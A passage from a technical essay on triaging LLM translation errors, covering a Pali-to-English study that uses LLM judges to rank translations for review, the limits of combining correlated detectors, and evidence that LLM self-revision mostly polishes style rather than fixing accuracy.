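*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this on translations from Pali into English. Three mid-priced LLMs translated 15,493 passages each. Metzger drew a sample of 3,000 translations, deliberately including many that looked risky. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 100 without a reference, and their average score set the review order.

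Metzger used two sets of labels to determine which translations had major errors. The same three LLMs labeled all 3,000 translations using a human translation as a reference, and Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 500.

| Share reviewed | Major errors found, LLM labels | Precision, LLM labels | Major errors found, human labels | Precision, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 82% | 24% | 88% |
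| 10% | 82% | 56% | 47% | 86% |
| 20% | 95% | 33% | 74% | 67% |

Precision here is the share of reviewed translations that had a major error. The results against the LLM labels are probably too good, because the models that ranked the translations also labelled the errors. But the columns for human labels make the method look worse than it is. Metzger's 500 translations included 91 with major errors, so a reviewer who read 25 of the 500, or 5 per cent, could have found at most 27 per cent of the 91. ROC AUC doesn't have this limit, and it fell only from 0.970 with the LLM labels to 0.924 with the human ones.

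Reviewing a tenth of the sample found 82 per cent of the errors that LLMs had labelled as major when stronger models did the scoring, but 61 per cent when the judges were in the same class as the translators. In a small trial, a public version of CometKiwi ranked the translations almost at random, though Pali is very different from the languages CometKiwi was built for.

Metzger also tried a warning rule that flagged a translation if any of the three strong judges scored it at 60 or below. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the sample. By the LLM labels, 80 per cent of those translations had a major error, but the rule found only 53 per cent of all major errors.

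The sample contained more errors than these models ordinarily produce. Metzger estimates that 2.9 per cent of all the translations have a major error, so even with a perfect ranking, at most 29 per cent of the passages in the riskiest tenth would have one. Major errors also include reversed meanings, omissions and mishandled doctrinal terms, as well as unsupported additions, and the study doesn't report how many of the additions the judges caught.

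Reviewing only the worst-scoring passages leaves the number of errors in the rest unknown. To estimate it, somebody also has to check a random sample. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show how automatic scores can reduce the number of segments people need to check when comparing translation systems. They average the difference between two systems' automatic scores over the unread segments, then correct it by the gap between human and automatic differences on the segments people did read. The proportion of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic differences, so a correlation of 0.6 would save about 36 per cent.

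Checking a random sample works for average quality, but not for very rare errors. If five of 1,000 segments contain an inserted fact, a random sample of 100 has about a 59 per cent chance of containing none of them.

### Combining detectors

A two-stage pipeline can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a coverage check that takes little compute finds 90 per cent of insertions and flags 10 per cent of correct segments. In the 1,000-segment report, it passes about 104 segments to an LLM judge. If the judge confirms 90 per cent of the real insertions and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the other flagged segments, about four correct flags and five false ones remain. This matches the better detector described earlier, and the judge has to process only about a tenth of the report.

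The calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both flag the same legitimate explicitations, such as "the Sambre river", the second stage removes fewer false alarms than expected. The second stage also can't recover an insertion that the first check missed, so the first threshold should err toward flagging too much.

Flagging a segment when either detector gives a positive result increases both recall and false alarms. Two independent detectors, each with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would together find 96 per cent of the insertions but flag almost 10 per cent of the correct segments.

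Metzger's results show that real detectors can be far from independent. One method translated the English back into Pali and compared the wording with the original. Another combined the rarity of the Pali wording with the distance between a translation and the other models' versions. When each selected a fifth of the sample, back-translation found 139 of the 207 major errors and the other method found 147. Together they found only 158, because both methods caught 128 of the same errors. Two independent methods with the same individual results would have found about 187.

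Adding weaker evidence to the strong judges' scores made the ranking worse. The rarity-and-distance score lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.935, and adding back-translation as well lowered it to 0.920. These were simple blends, so a method that learned better weights might have done less harm. The rarity of the source wording also can't reveal an insertion, because it is the same whatever the translation says. It is more useful for deciding which passages to send to an expensive judge. Metzger recommends using it that way but didn't test the whole pipeline.

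Independent detectors can still miss many errors if each one is weak. In Wang and Hu's Yoruba test, round-trip entailment and LaBSE together performed almost exactly as two independent detectors would, but still missed more than half of the reversed meanings.

Fusing several LLM judges raised recall in the ORBIT tests, but adding more of them eventually produced too many false flags.

### What happens after a flag

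The safest response is for someone who knows both languages to check the segment. Automated systems more often translate the text again. When the web-based system that Yu describes rejects a translation, it keeps any complete paragraphs it can safely match to the source and sends the rest to another LLM. If the output has lost most of the text, the system discards the whole output. After a limited number of attempts, it uses an ordinary machine translation service instead and labels the result so that readers can tell. Yu's tests check whether the software follows these rules but don't measure whether the new translation is more accurate.

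Retranslating until the detector stops objecting has the same weakness as QE reranking, so a different detector should make the final check.

An LLM can also revise the existing translation. For *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, professional translators assessed more than a million words of literary translation before and after LLMs revised their own work. With a general request to improve the translation, the scores, on a 100-point scale, changed as follows:

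| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Revision mainly polished the language. Accuracy improved only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose original translations were the least accurate. The pattern was the same when the models were asked to list the errors before revising, and accuracy fell slightly for the other three models. The lists were unreliable and overlapped little with those of a separate LLM judge.

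Revision did better in a smaller comparison. Translators who saw DeepSeek-V3's versions side by side found the revised one more accurate in 50 per cent of cases and less accurate in 16 per cent. Nearly all of that advantage came from Spanish, where they judged the revised version more accurate in 37 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German. Smoother wording may also have made the revised text seem more accurate than it was.

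When the models revised one segment at a time, they typically changed 25 to 40 per cent of the text rather than finding and fixing individual mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 was no more likely to change low-confidence words than high-confidence ones. Its revisions made the text more probable as ordinary writing but, in most settings, less probable as a translation of the source.

A narrower prompt might work better. In an automatic evaluation of DeepSeek-V3, a prompt focused on accuracy raised the accuracy score by 1.0, while the general prompt lowered it by 0.2. WMT (2025) set a task closer to repairing flagged errors. Systems received error annotations and had to correct the translation with as few changes as possible. Lavie and colleagues report that minimal correction remained difficult even with the annotations.

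Automatically repairing every flagged segment is risky when most flags are false. In the example with 54 flags, the software would edit 50 correct segments to fix four incorrect ones. If one in ten of the unnecessary edits introduced an error, the report would gain five errors and lose at most four. For a flag like "at six hospitals", the software could instead propose deleting those three words and leave the decision to a reviewer who can see the German sentence.
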